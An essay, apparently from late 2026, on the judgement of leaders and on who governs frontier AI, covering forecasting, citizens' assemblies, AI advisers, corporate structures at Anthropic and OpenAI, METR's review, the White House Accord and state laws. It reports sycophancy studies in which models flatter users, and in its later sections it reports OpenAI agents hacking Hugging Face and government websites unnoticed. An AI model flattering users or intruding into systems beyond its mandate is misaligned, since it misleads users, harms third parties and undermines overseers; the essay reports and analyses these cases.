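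It is less clear that better forecasts lead to better decisions. Most of the forecasting questions had a clear answer within a year, but a minister deciding whether to restrict an AI model needs to know what would happen with and without the restriction, and we only ever observe one of these. She also has to weigh a small risk of catastrophe against a large loss of income. British officials have run an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, since 2020, but there is little public evidence on whether it has changed policy.

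Good forecasters can also be badly wrong about a technology unlike earlier ones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked tournament champions and AI specialists when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The champions gave it a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. It usually helps to start from how often similar events have happened, but this can mislead forecasters when nothing similar has happened before.

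### Ordinary citizens with time to think

A society can ask a group of ordinary people to study a question for its leaders, instead of improving the leaders' own judgement. Governments usually choose the members of a *citizens' assembly* by lot, adjusted to match the population in age, sex and region. The members hear experts and campaigners, discuss the issue in small groups and vote on recommendations. The Cambridge board that reviewed DNA research was similar, except that an official picked its members.

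In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a weekend of deliberation and compared them with a control group that stayed at home. The participants' views moved closer together on the issues that divided the parties most. The experiment shows that deliberation can reduce polarisation, but people who agree more aren't necessarily right.

Governments vary widely in what they do with the results. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended allowing abortion. Politicians had avoided the issue for decades, but they held a referendum the next year, and 66% of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. A later assembly recommended changing what the constitution said about families and care. The government rewrote the proposals, and in 2024 voters rejected both, with 68% and 74% voting against.

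In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without a filter". He then rejected some of them, and the government weakened many others. When the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. An assembly's influence therefore depends a great deal on whether politicians commit beforehand to a specific next step, such as a referendum.

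Assemblies are also slow and expensive, and AI could make them much cheaper. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, tested an AI mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain. It worked like this:

1. Each member of a small group privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafted several statements meant to express what the group could agree on.
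3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picked the one that should have the widest support.
4. Members criticised it, and the system produced a revised version.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and group members' views moved closer together. The best statements followed the majority but included points from those who disagreed. But the human mediators were participants rather than trained professionals, and the system didn't check whether the opinions were factually correct. Whoever controls such a mediator could nudge thousands of groups in the same direction without anyone noticing.

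Taiwan has gone further than most governments in consulting citizens. In 2024 it invited several hundred randomly chosen citizens to discuss online fraud, including fake adverts that used AI to imitate celebrities. They met by video in small groups with an automated moderator. That summer the legislature passed a law making platforms responsible for checking who pays for adverts. The government already wanted to act against fraud, so we can't tell how much the discussions influenced the law.

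AI could also make deliberation fairer. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Serge Sharoff, who argues that public debate favours people who know the right vocabulary. A language model could explain official documents in plain words and help a care worker turn her experience into an argument. Sharoff warns that it could also introduce errors and biases.

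### Should the informed have more say?

The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks democracies rely too much on poorly informed voters. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he compares voters to a jury. We wouldn't let a jury convict someone if its members had ignored the evidence, and voters, like jurors, impose their decisions on people who can't escape them. But a single vote almost never changes a result, so voters have little reason to study the issues.

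Brennan suggests experimenting with *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable. In one version, everyone votes and takes a short test of basic political facts. Statisticians then estimate how the public would have voted if everyone had got full marks, adjusting for differences such as income and race. The government adopts that result.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a large, diverse group can make better decisions than a few clever people. One of her arguments builds on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with one right answer, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, more often than an expert who is right 80% of the time.

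But if each person has a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right just 2% of the time. Brennan thinks voters are often in this position, because they share misconceptions about subjects such as trade. Their mistakes aren't independent either, and they could become less so if millions of people ask the same few AI models how to vote.

Landemore also argues, without relying on these numbers, that nobody knows in advance which problems a government will face or whose knowledge it will need. A group chosen by lot is likely to include someone who has been a tenant, a nurse or a prisoner. She therefore wants randomly selected assemblies to take over much of the work of elected politicians. She and Brennan continued their debate in a joint book, *Debating Democracy* (2021).

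The evidence on wise reasoning counts against Brennan. In two studies that Grossmann and Brienza describe, people with more education or income reasoned less wisely about conflicts with others, even after the researchers adjusted for age and mental ability. A political knowledge test would probably give these people more influence. They might still know more about trade, because the studies covered only disputes between people and groups, but disputes of that kind make up much of politics.

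History also gives us reason to be careful, because the Parliament that neglected the handloom weavers represented the better-educated part of the country but had little reason to care about them. Adjusting for income, as Brennan suggests, would help, but someone would still have to write the test and choose the statistical model, and a government could manipulate both.

Brennan is right that many voters know little, and Landemore's theorem doesn't solve that problem. Citizens' assemblies are a better answer than giving informed people extra votes, because they inform a representative group instead of selecting people who are already informed. They seem most useful for advising on specific questions. There is much less evidence that they could run a government, which has to make hundreds of connected decisions and answer for them later.

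### Advice from AI

Some advisers tell leaders only what they want to hear. AI could give every minister or mayor an expert second opinion within seconds, or it could flatter them more than any previous adviser has.

In one encouraging experiment, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2025) gave 991 people forecasting questions. Those who could consult a leading language model were 24 to 28% more accurate than a control group whose weaker model gave no forecasts. This is a bigger gain than an hour of training produced in the earlier tournaments, although the study used only a handful of questions.

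Executives who consulted ChatGPT made worse predictions than those who talked to colleagues, in a study that José Parra-Moyano and colleagues described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025. More than 300 managers predicted Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Half then discussed it with colleagues and half asked ChatGPT, before everyone made a second prediction. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious. This difference in confidence is more informative than the difference in accuracy, because one share price over one month is weak evidence about accuracy.

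Models can also make people surer of themselves by agreeing with them, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming somebody. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, which is close to the opposite of wise reasoning. They also rated the model's answers as better and trusted it more, so a leader who can choose her AI adviser may well choose one that flatters her.

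The effect of AI advice may also depend on who receives it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor. Owners who had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. If this is true of politicians too, AI advice would widen the gap between good and bad ones, making it more important to choose good ones.

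An AI system can also ask questions instead of giving answers. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, randomly assigned 400 people to talk to a language model about either intellectual humility or an unrelated topic. In the humility group, the model explained the idea, asked people to apply it to examples, and then had them come up with situations from their own lives while it questioned their assumptions.

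Humility rose by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale in the group that had just learned that humility is good and by 0.07 in the other, and the difference of 0.19 was just as large two weeks later. About 14.5% of the first group improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 4.5% of the second. The effect didn't differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. But the researchers measured humility with a six-item questionnaire, and people in the first group may have known which answers to give. The researchers didn't test whether participants changed their minds more readily when they were wrong.

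In *3 big questions to prepare leaders for the age of artificial intelligence*, Daniel Kang, a former technology investor, suggests that students write a two-page policy brief without AI and then defend it under questioning. He points out that American law makes chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts, and argues that people can't take responsibility for decisions they don't understand. He offers no data, but the exercise would at least show whether a future minister could tell when her AI adviser was wrong.

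None of these experiments involved heads of government, and the models in them are now out of date. Newer models make fewer factual mistakes, which should make their advice more useful but could also make leaders less likely to check it. On this evidence, a leader should write down her own view before consulting AI, ask the AI for the strongest case against that view, and discuss the answer with people who are free to disagree.

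### Removing leaders who fail

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1945 that we should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage. He thought people had spent too long asking who should rule. Research on leaders gives his view a lot of support, because we can rarely tell which leaders are good for growth, and even wise people act foolishly on some days.

Democracies replace their leaders much more often than autocracies do. Berry and Fowler found that about 27% of leaders in democracies leave office each year, compared with 5.5% in autocracies. At those rates, the average leader would last less than four years in a democracy and about 18 in an autocracy. But voters aren't very precise in telling good leaders from bad. When a democracy's growth was one standard deviation above usual, its leader's chance of leaving the next year fell by less than 3 percentage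 points. Frequent elections and term limits remove many good leaders along with the bad ones, but they limit how long a disastrous leader can stay.

The prospect of removal can also improve behaviour. Brazil's government picks towns by lottery and audits how they spend federal money. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used these audits to compare mayors who could stand again with those who had reached their term limit. The mayors who could be re-elected stole or misused 27% less. This evidence concerns honesty rather than wisdom, but it comes from real decisions by real politicians, unlike most of the evidence on training and advice.

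The evidence is therefore strongest for accountability and removal, followed by selection. Research from Sweden and Italy shows that rules and parties can influence who stands for office. Training reliably improves short-term forecasts but hasn't yet been shown to improve policy. Advice can help or harm, depending on whether the adviser has a reason to disagree.

Checking leaders only after they have made a decision may suit AI less well than most of politics. Voters can replace a leader who mismanages the economy, and her successor can usually repair much of the damage. They can't recall a dangerous model after somebody has published it, or easily remove a leader who has used AI to make herself independent of them. Decisions like these have to be checked before they are made, for example by requiring the agreement of several people whom the leader can't dismiss.

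## Who steers AI now, and what do they know?

In the United States and Britain, the companies that build frontier models still decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Their boards can overrule the executives, at least on paper. Six companies have signed a voluntary safety agreement with the White House, three American states have passed laws requiring developers to disclose serious risks, and Britain runs an institute that tests models with the developers' permission. China requires a security review before a company offers a chatbot to the public.

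To decide wisely, the people in charge need to understand the AI systems, hear bad news, have the power to act on it, and answer to someone. As of December 2026, none of these companies or governments clearly meets all four conditions.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means that its directors have to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. In October it filed the papers it needs to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides most of the control between two small groups:

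- **The Long-Term Benefit Trust** holds a special share that lets its trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic intends the trustees to be independent and to have no financial stake in the company.
- **The seven co-founders** will jointly hold another special share, with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

Anthropic's founders would win a vote by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every other shareholder opposed them. If most of the founders can't agree, the votes from their share are split in the same proportions as the public's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Outside investors can therefore affect the result only when the founders are divided. The founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the arrangement.

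The four current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They know a lot about running institutions and advising governments, but none made a career in AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds would matter less if they could demand internal data and hire their own technical advisers. Outsiders can't check whether they have these powers, because the trust agreement isn't public. The trustees can also block some important company decisions, on terms Anthropic hasn't disclosed, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

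The trust's majority on the board has also been weaker in practice than on paper. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was empty (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the right to break a tie. The trustees could restore the majority by filling the seat.

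Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee.

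The trustees choose their own successors, so hardly anyone outside the company can remove a bad one. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. That would check the trustees, but it would give that power to the people the trust is supposed to supervise.

### The five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board tested its power over a popular chief executive in November 2023. The non-profit board controlled the company and had no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November, four of its six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

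The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but he was back within five days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its compute, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also stood to lose money, since OpenAI had been about to let staff sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. When Altman returned, three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

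The board had been short of information as well as power. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The directors also told the staff very little about why they had fired Altman, which gave employees no grounds to take their side. A law firm's review concluded in 2024 that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal.

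Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty if they tried to replace its leaders, because its researchers could leave and its main suppliers of compute could side with the founders. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, Anthropic's leaders and staff could also win such a dispute by voting, without the threat to walk out that won it for their counterparts at OpenAI.

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, now appoints and can dismiss the directors of the business, although it owned only about 26% of the shares at the time of the change, slightly less than Microsoft. The foundation's safety committee, chaired by the machine learning professor Zico Kolter, can halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to the change on conditions they can enforce, so OpenAI's directors answer to public officials more directly than Anthropic's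 trustees do. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the board they were supposed to supervise.

A committee can halt a release only if it hears about the problem in time. *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI employees had warned managers that the company wasn't adequately monitoring new models during tests. Görgen (2026) recounts in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the employees were told testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Months later, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face.

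### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outsiders usually know only what a company chooses to publish. METR, a non-profit in California that tests frontier models, had much more access to Anthropic in 2026. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on compute, staffing and the test scores of unreleased models, but didn't try those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

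METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a process that could turn a short lead into a large one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times as fast or as high as 3 times.

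The main evidence METR could publish was an index combining many tests of ability. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On these numbers alone, "about twice" would be a fairly shaky estimate, but METR also relied on evidence it couldn't publish.

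Anthropic had given a more cautious account in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

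The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public version would have left readers with a very different impression from the private one. The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

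METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's reporting in May, finding that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Staff impressions can differ greatly from actual results. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's progress was about twice as fast.

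**The redactions.** Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and point out where redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of Anthropic's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

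This reason is plausible. If rivals learned how to double their pace, everyone would have less time to prepare. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and the public can't tell which motive is real. An official with the right clearance could read the full evidence without passing it to competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

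METR understood the systems and heard the bad news, but it could only advise. Anthropic could refuse METR's requests for data or decide not to invite it back.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.) It asks companies that build frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

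1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use. They should cover help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and stop the model from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own check.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

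The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force agreed some with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company should form its safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of its board committee. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

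Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He and his colleagues answer to an elected president, but the accord gives them no power to punish a company that misses a deadline. They may not hear bad news either, because the auditors report to the company's board and, as Görgen points out, no public authority receives their findings.

The federal government has other sources of information. A separate voluntary framework, which supports an executive order of 2 June, gives it priority access to frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) criticised the government for keeping the framework confidential. Companies have also privately told officials about discoveries, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with weaknesses in encryption. Some officials may therefore know a great deal about the newest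 models, but voters can't judge how well they use this knowledge.

### Laws in three states

American states have gone further than the federal government by making some disclosures compulsory. California's law, SB 53, came into force in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest rules are for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers have to:

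- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
- send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that they use internally, normally every three months.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

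New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers large developers with revenue above $500 million. It requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will start in 2028.

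These fines are tiny for the companies involved. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $7.6 million an hour, so eight minutes of revenue would cover a $1 million fine. The laws are more likely to work through embarrassment, because journalists, investors and courts can cite the breach when a company breaks its own published framework.

State officials will hear more bad news than before, but mostly from the companies' own accounts. California's law lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they explain the redactions where possible and keep the originals for five years. The Illinois audits should give an independent view, but 2028 is a long time to wait when open models catch up with the best closed ones in less than a year. If progress is now twice as fast as before, even the quarterly summaries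 would be slow, because each would cover what used to take six months.

Governors and attorneys general answer to voters, but they could lose these powers. The *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* proposes overriding state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator. The proposal hadn't become law when AGORA, a database of AI policy, collected it in July.

### Britain's institute and the Manchester Compact

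Britain has focused on understanding AI. The government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute employs specialists, including some from leading AI companies, who test models, often before release. Companies cooperate voluntarily, and the institute can't stop them from releasing a model.

British officials evidently do hear bad news about AI. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute warned that models were increasingly solving hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes it harder for people to see what the models are doing. The institute is part of a government department whose ministers answer to Parliament. Britain therefore does well on understanding, information and accountability, but it has little power over the companies, which are mostly American.

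The prime minister, Andy Burnham, is trying to get some of that power through diplomacy. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), his office set out a plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He has indicated that international principles should come before the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee called for in September.

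The compact will compete with the American-backed Carolina Principles, which all the G20's members, including Britain and China, have endorsed. Those principles encourage governments to avoid creating new regulators and to work closely with industry. Neither the compact nor the Carolina Principles would be legally binding on its own. A domestic law would take effect sooner than a treaty, but a company could respond to a strict law by launching its models later in Britain than elsewhere, as some American technology companies have done in the European Union.

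Company leaders also have unusually good access to the politicians who would negotiate such an agreement. *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy* (Sitaraman, 2026) reports that at the G7 summit in June 2026, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat on either side of President Trump, and Dario Amodei sat beside President Macron. Heads of government can learn a lot from these executives, but when deciding whether to regulate their companies, they also need advice from people outside them.

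### China's power to say no

According to *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), China's government treats AI partly as a strategic industry, partly as infrastructure to secure, and partly as a source of content to control. Concern about content led to some of its most specific rules. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The assessment covers privacy and discrimination as well as whether the service's answers break political rules.

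The Chinese government can overrule a company. In November 2020, regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's initial public offering, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. No American or British official has comparable freedom to intervene in an AI company.

It is less clear that China's leaders would know when to use this power. The registration rules don't apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research, so the government could miss a dangerous unreleased system. Officials also have career incentives to hide trouble, which have distorted other reports to Beijing. These officials answer to the Communist Party, and neither voters nor independent courts can correct the party if it makes a mistake.

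### Should companies police themselves?

Görgen makes the critics' case against the White House Accord, arguing that companies that had failed to contain their own AI won official approval to supervise themselves. OpenAI's agents had accessed websites belonging to the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company didn't notice the intrusions, which were found by Transluce, an independent laboratory.

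In June another OpenAI agent broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. It therefore took at least ten days to report the intrusion, more than three times as long as New York's new deadline for critical incidents. OpenAI then left the case off a list of incidents it published.

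OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own standards body, which would define how companies report incidents. Görgen objects that the companies would be writing the rules they had failed to follow. But most of the failures he lists are OpenAI's, and the accord covers five other companies.

Outside auditors won't necessarily solve the problem, because each company will choose and presumably pay its own. In 2000, for example, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and it approved accounts that hid huge debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect financial auditors, but no such body inspects AI auditors.

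The accord's defenders prefer cooperation to regulation. The vice president praised this approach at the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The best argument for cooperation is that officials know less than the companies and move more slowly. A legislature could spend a year writing a safety test that is obsolete before it takes effect. The companies can change a voluntary standard in weeks, and they have promised board committees and outside audits that federal law didn't require.

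The argument about speed is weaker than it looks. California's governor signed SB 53 exactly a year before the accord, and the law took effect three months later. The companies have had about as long to meet their first deadlines. Legislators did need most of 2025 to pass the law, after the governor vetoed a broader bill in 2024. But they didn't have to predict what AI would be able to do, because the law mainly requires companies to disclose their own plans and problems.

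Lack of expertise is a more serious problem, but governments can fix it. Britain has hired people who can test frontier models. METR's investigation took two and a half people eleven weeks, about half a year's work for one person, which any rich country could afford. METR could do the work because Anthropic let it see the data, and a government could require companies to give such access. Its inspectors could then read the evidence that companies redact from public reports, and the auditors could send their findings to the inspectors as well as to the board.

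## Do public voices that simplify AI distort policy?

Politicians also respond to voters, very few of whom will ever read an auditor's report. Most people learn about AI from journalists, popular authors, campaigners and company executives. Some of these are *simplifying public voices*, people or groups with a large audience who reduce a complex question to one cause, one danger or one remedy. Critics worry that they lead governments into bad policy in four steps:

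1. The media reward simple and confident claims.
2. The public takes up these claims.
3. Politicians respond to the public.
4. The resulting policy fits the problem badly.

If any of these steps fails, we can't blame the simplifier for the policy.

### Fame and accuracy

News websites have a reason to prefer alarming claims. In 2023 Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed experiments in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same story. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by about 2.3%. The effect is small and concerns negative wording rather than simplification, but an editor who tests headlines every day will notice it.

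The best-known evidence about confident experts comes from Philip Tetlock, who collected 28,000 forecasts about international affairs from 284 experts and described the results in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007). He classed some experts as hedgehogs, who applied one big theory to everything, and others as foxes, who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds. Foxes consistently forecast better than hedgehogs, while conservatives did no better or worse than liberals.

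Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives the scores on a scale where the average expert gets 0 and higher is better. Foxes scored 0.015 and hedgehogs scored −0.025, worse than the −0.01 expected from random guessing. Hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them. Well-known experts also tended to be less accurate, but the correlation was mild and not statistically significant, according to Overcoming Bias. An expert's style of thinking is therefore a much better warning sign of inaccuracy than fame.

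People often oversimplify Tetlock's study into "experts know nothing". Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out that the experts clearly outperformed Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts were dreadful. The study supports the idea that hedgehogs, the confident simplifiers, are often wrong, but it didn't test whether television producers prefer them, so it doesn't support the claim that the media make them famous.

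### How a fear feeds on itself

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how a whole country can come to believe a weak claim. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. The more people talk about a danger, the more easily examples come to mind, which leads people to talk about it even more. Kuran and Sunstein call this an *availability cascade*.

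The claim persists for two reasons. Some people repeat it because they assume that others know more than they do. Other people privately doubt it but repeat it to avoid disapproval.

A simple model shows how the first motive can produce wide agreement from little evidence. Suppose people announce in turn whether they think a chemical is dangerous, and each person's private hunch is right 70% of the time. If the first two both say "dangerous", the third should agree even if her own hunch is "safe", because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a thousand people may agree based on only two hunches. The chance that two agreeing hunches are both wrong is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. If all thousand had judged independently, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

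Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. A chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste there before selling the land to the school board for $1. After heavy rain in 1976 the canal overflowed, and local newspapers reported burnt children and black sludge. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, went door to door organising protests and later took coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news.

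In 1978 the governor, facing a close election, agreed to move 239 families. Two years later somebody leaked a study that other scientists had not yet reviewed, which had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Residents then held two federal officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Congress soon passed a law to clean up abandoned waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the cleanup. Reviewers later discredited the chromosome study, and follow-up research found no unusual pattern of illness among residents.

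This is the best-documented case of all four steps happening in order, but it isn't as clear as Kuran and Sunstein suggest. Researchers from New York's health department reported in 2011 that more babies than expected had been born prematurely beside the canal before the evacuation. Officials also made the panic worse by giving frightened residents tables of test results without explaining them. And the Environmental Protection Agency was already drafting a law on waste sites before the story broke, so the publicity sped up a policy that specialists wanted.

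Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. They propose protecting civil servants from sudden public demands, having scientists review the evidence first, and publishing reliable information about risks.

Sunstein made a similar case in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected in *Fear of Democracy* (2005) that leaving such decisions to expert cost-benefit analysis would detach the law from what people value. People who disagree about a risk often disagree about what kind of society they want. Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that culture influences fears largely through the limits of human reasoning. Kahan and Slovic answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006) that a democracy can't simply dismiss public fears as faulty reasoning.

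Each side is right about a different part of the decision. Values should influence whether people accept a risk, but we can't use them to estimate how many people a chemical will poison.

### The loud years of 2023 and 2024

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) argues that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts. He says these people used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. In his view, this made a backlash inevitable, and by 2025 politicians were thinking mainly about AI's opportunities, although the real danger had grown closer.

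Amodei co-founded and runs Anthropic, so he has a stake in which warnings people consider sensible. He recommends limited rules for now, which would cost his company much less than the pause many of these critics wanted. He names nobody, which makes his claim hard to check. The shift had other plausible causes, including the election of a president who had promised to repeal the previous administration's AI order, and an investment boom that made AI important to the whole economy.

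Amodei had also backed a very simple message himself. In May 2023 he, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Eight days later Britain announced the summit at which it launched its AI Safety Institute. The statement may not have prompted the summit, because the prime minister had met all three men the week before it. But Britain still created one of the best-informed public bodies in the field during the period that Amodei criticises.

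**Yuval Noah Harari** is probably the most widely read author to warn about AI and power. His argument that AI favours dictatorships leaves out a lot, and scholars have also criticised his other work. In a 2014 *Guardian* review of *Sapiens*, the philosopher Galen Strawson found much of the book extremely interesting but spoiled by "carelessness, exaggeration and sensationalism". In *Current Affairs* in 2022, the neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan accused Harari of sacrificing science to storytelling, and worried that powerful people treated him as a prophet on subjects outside his field.

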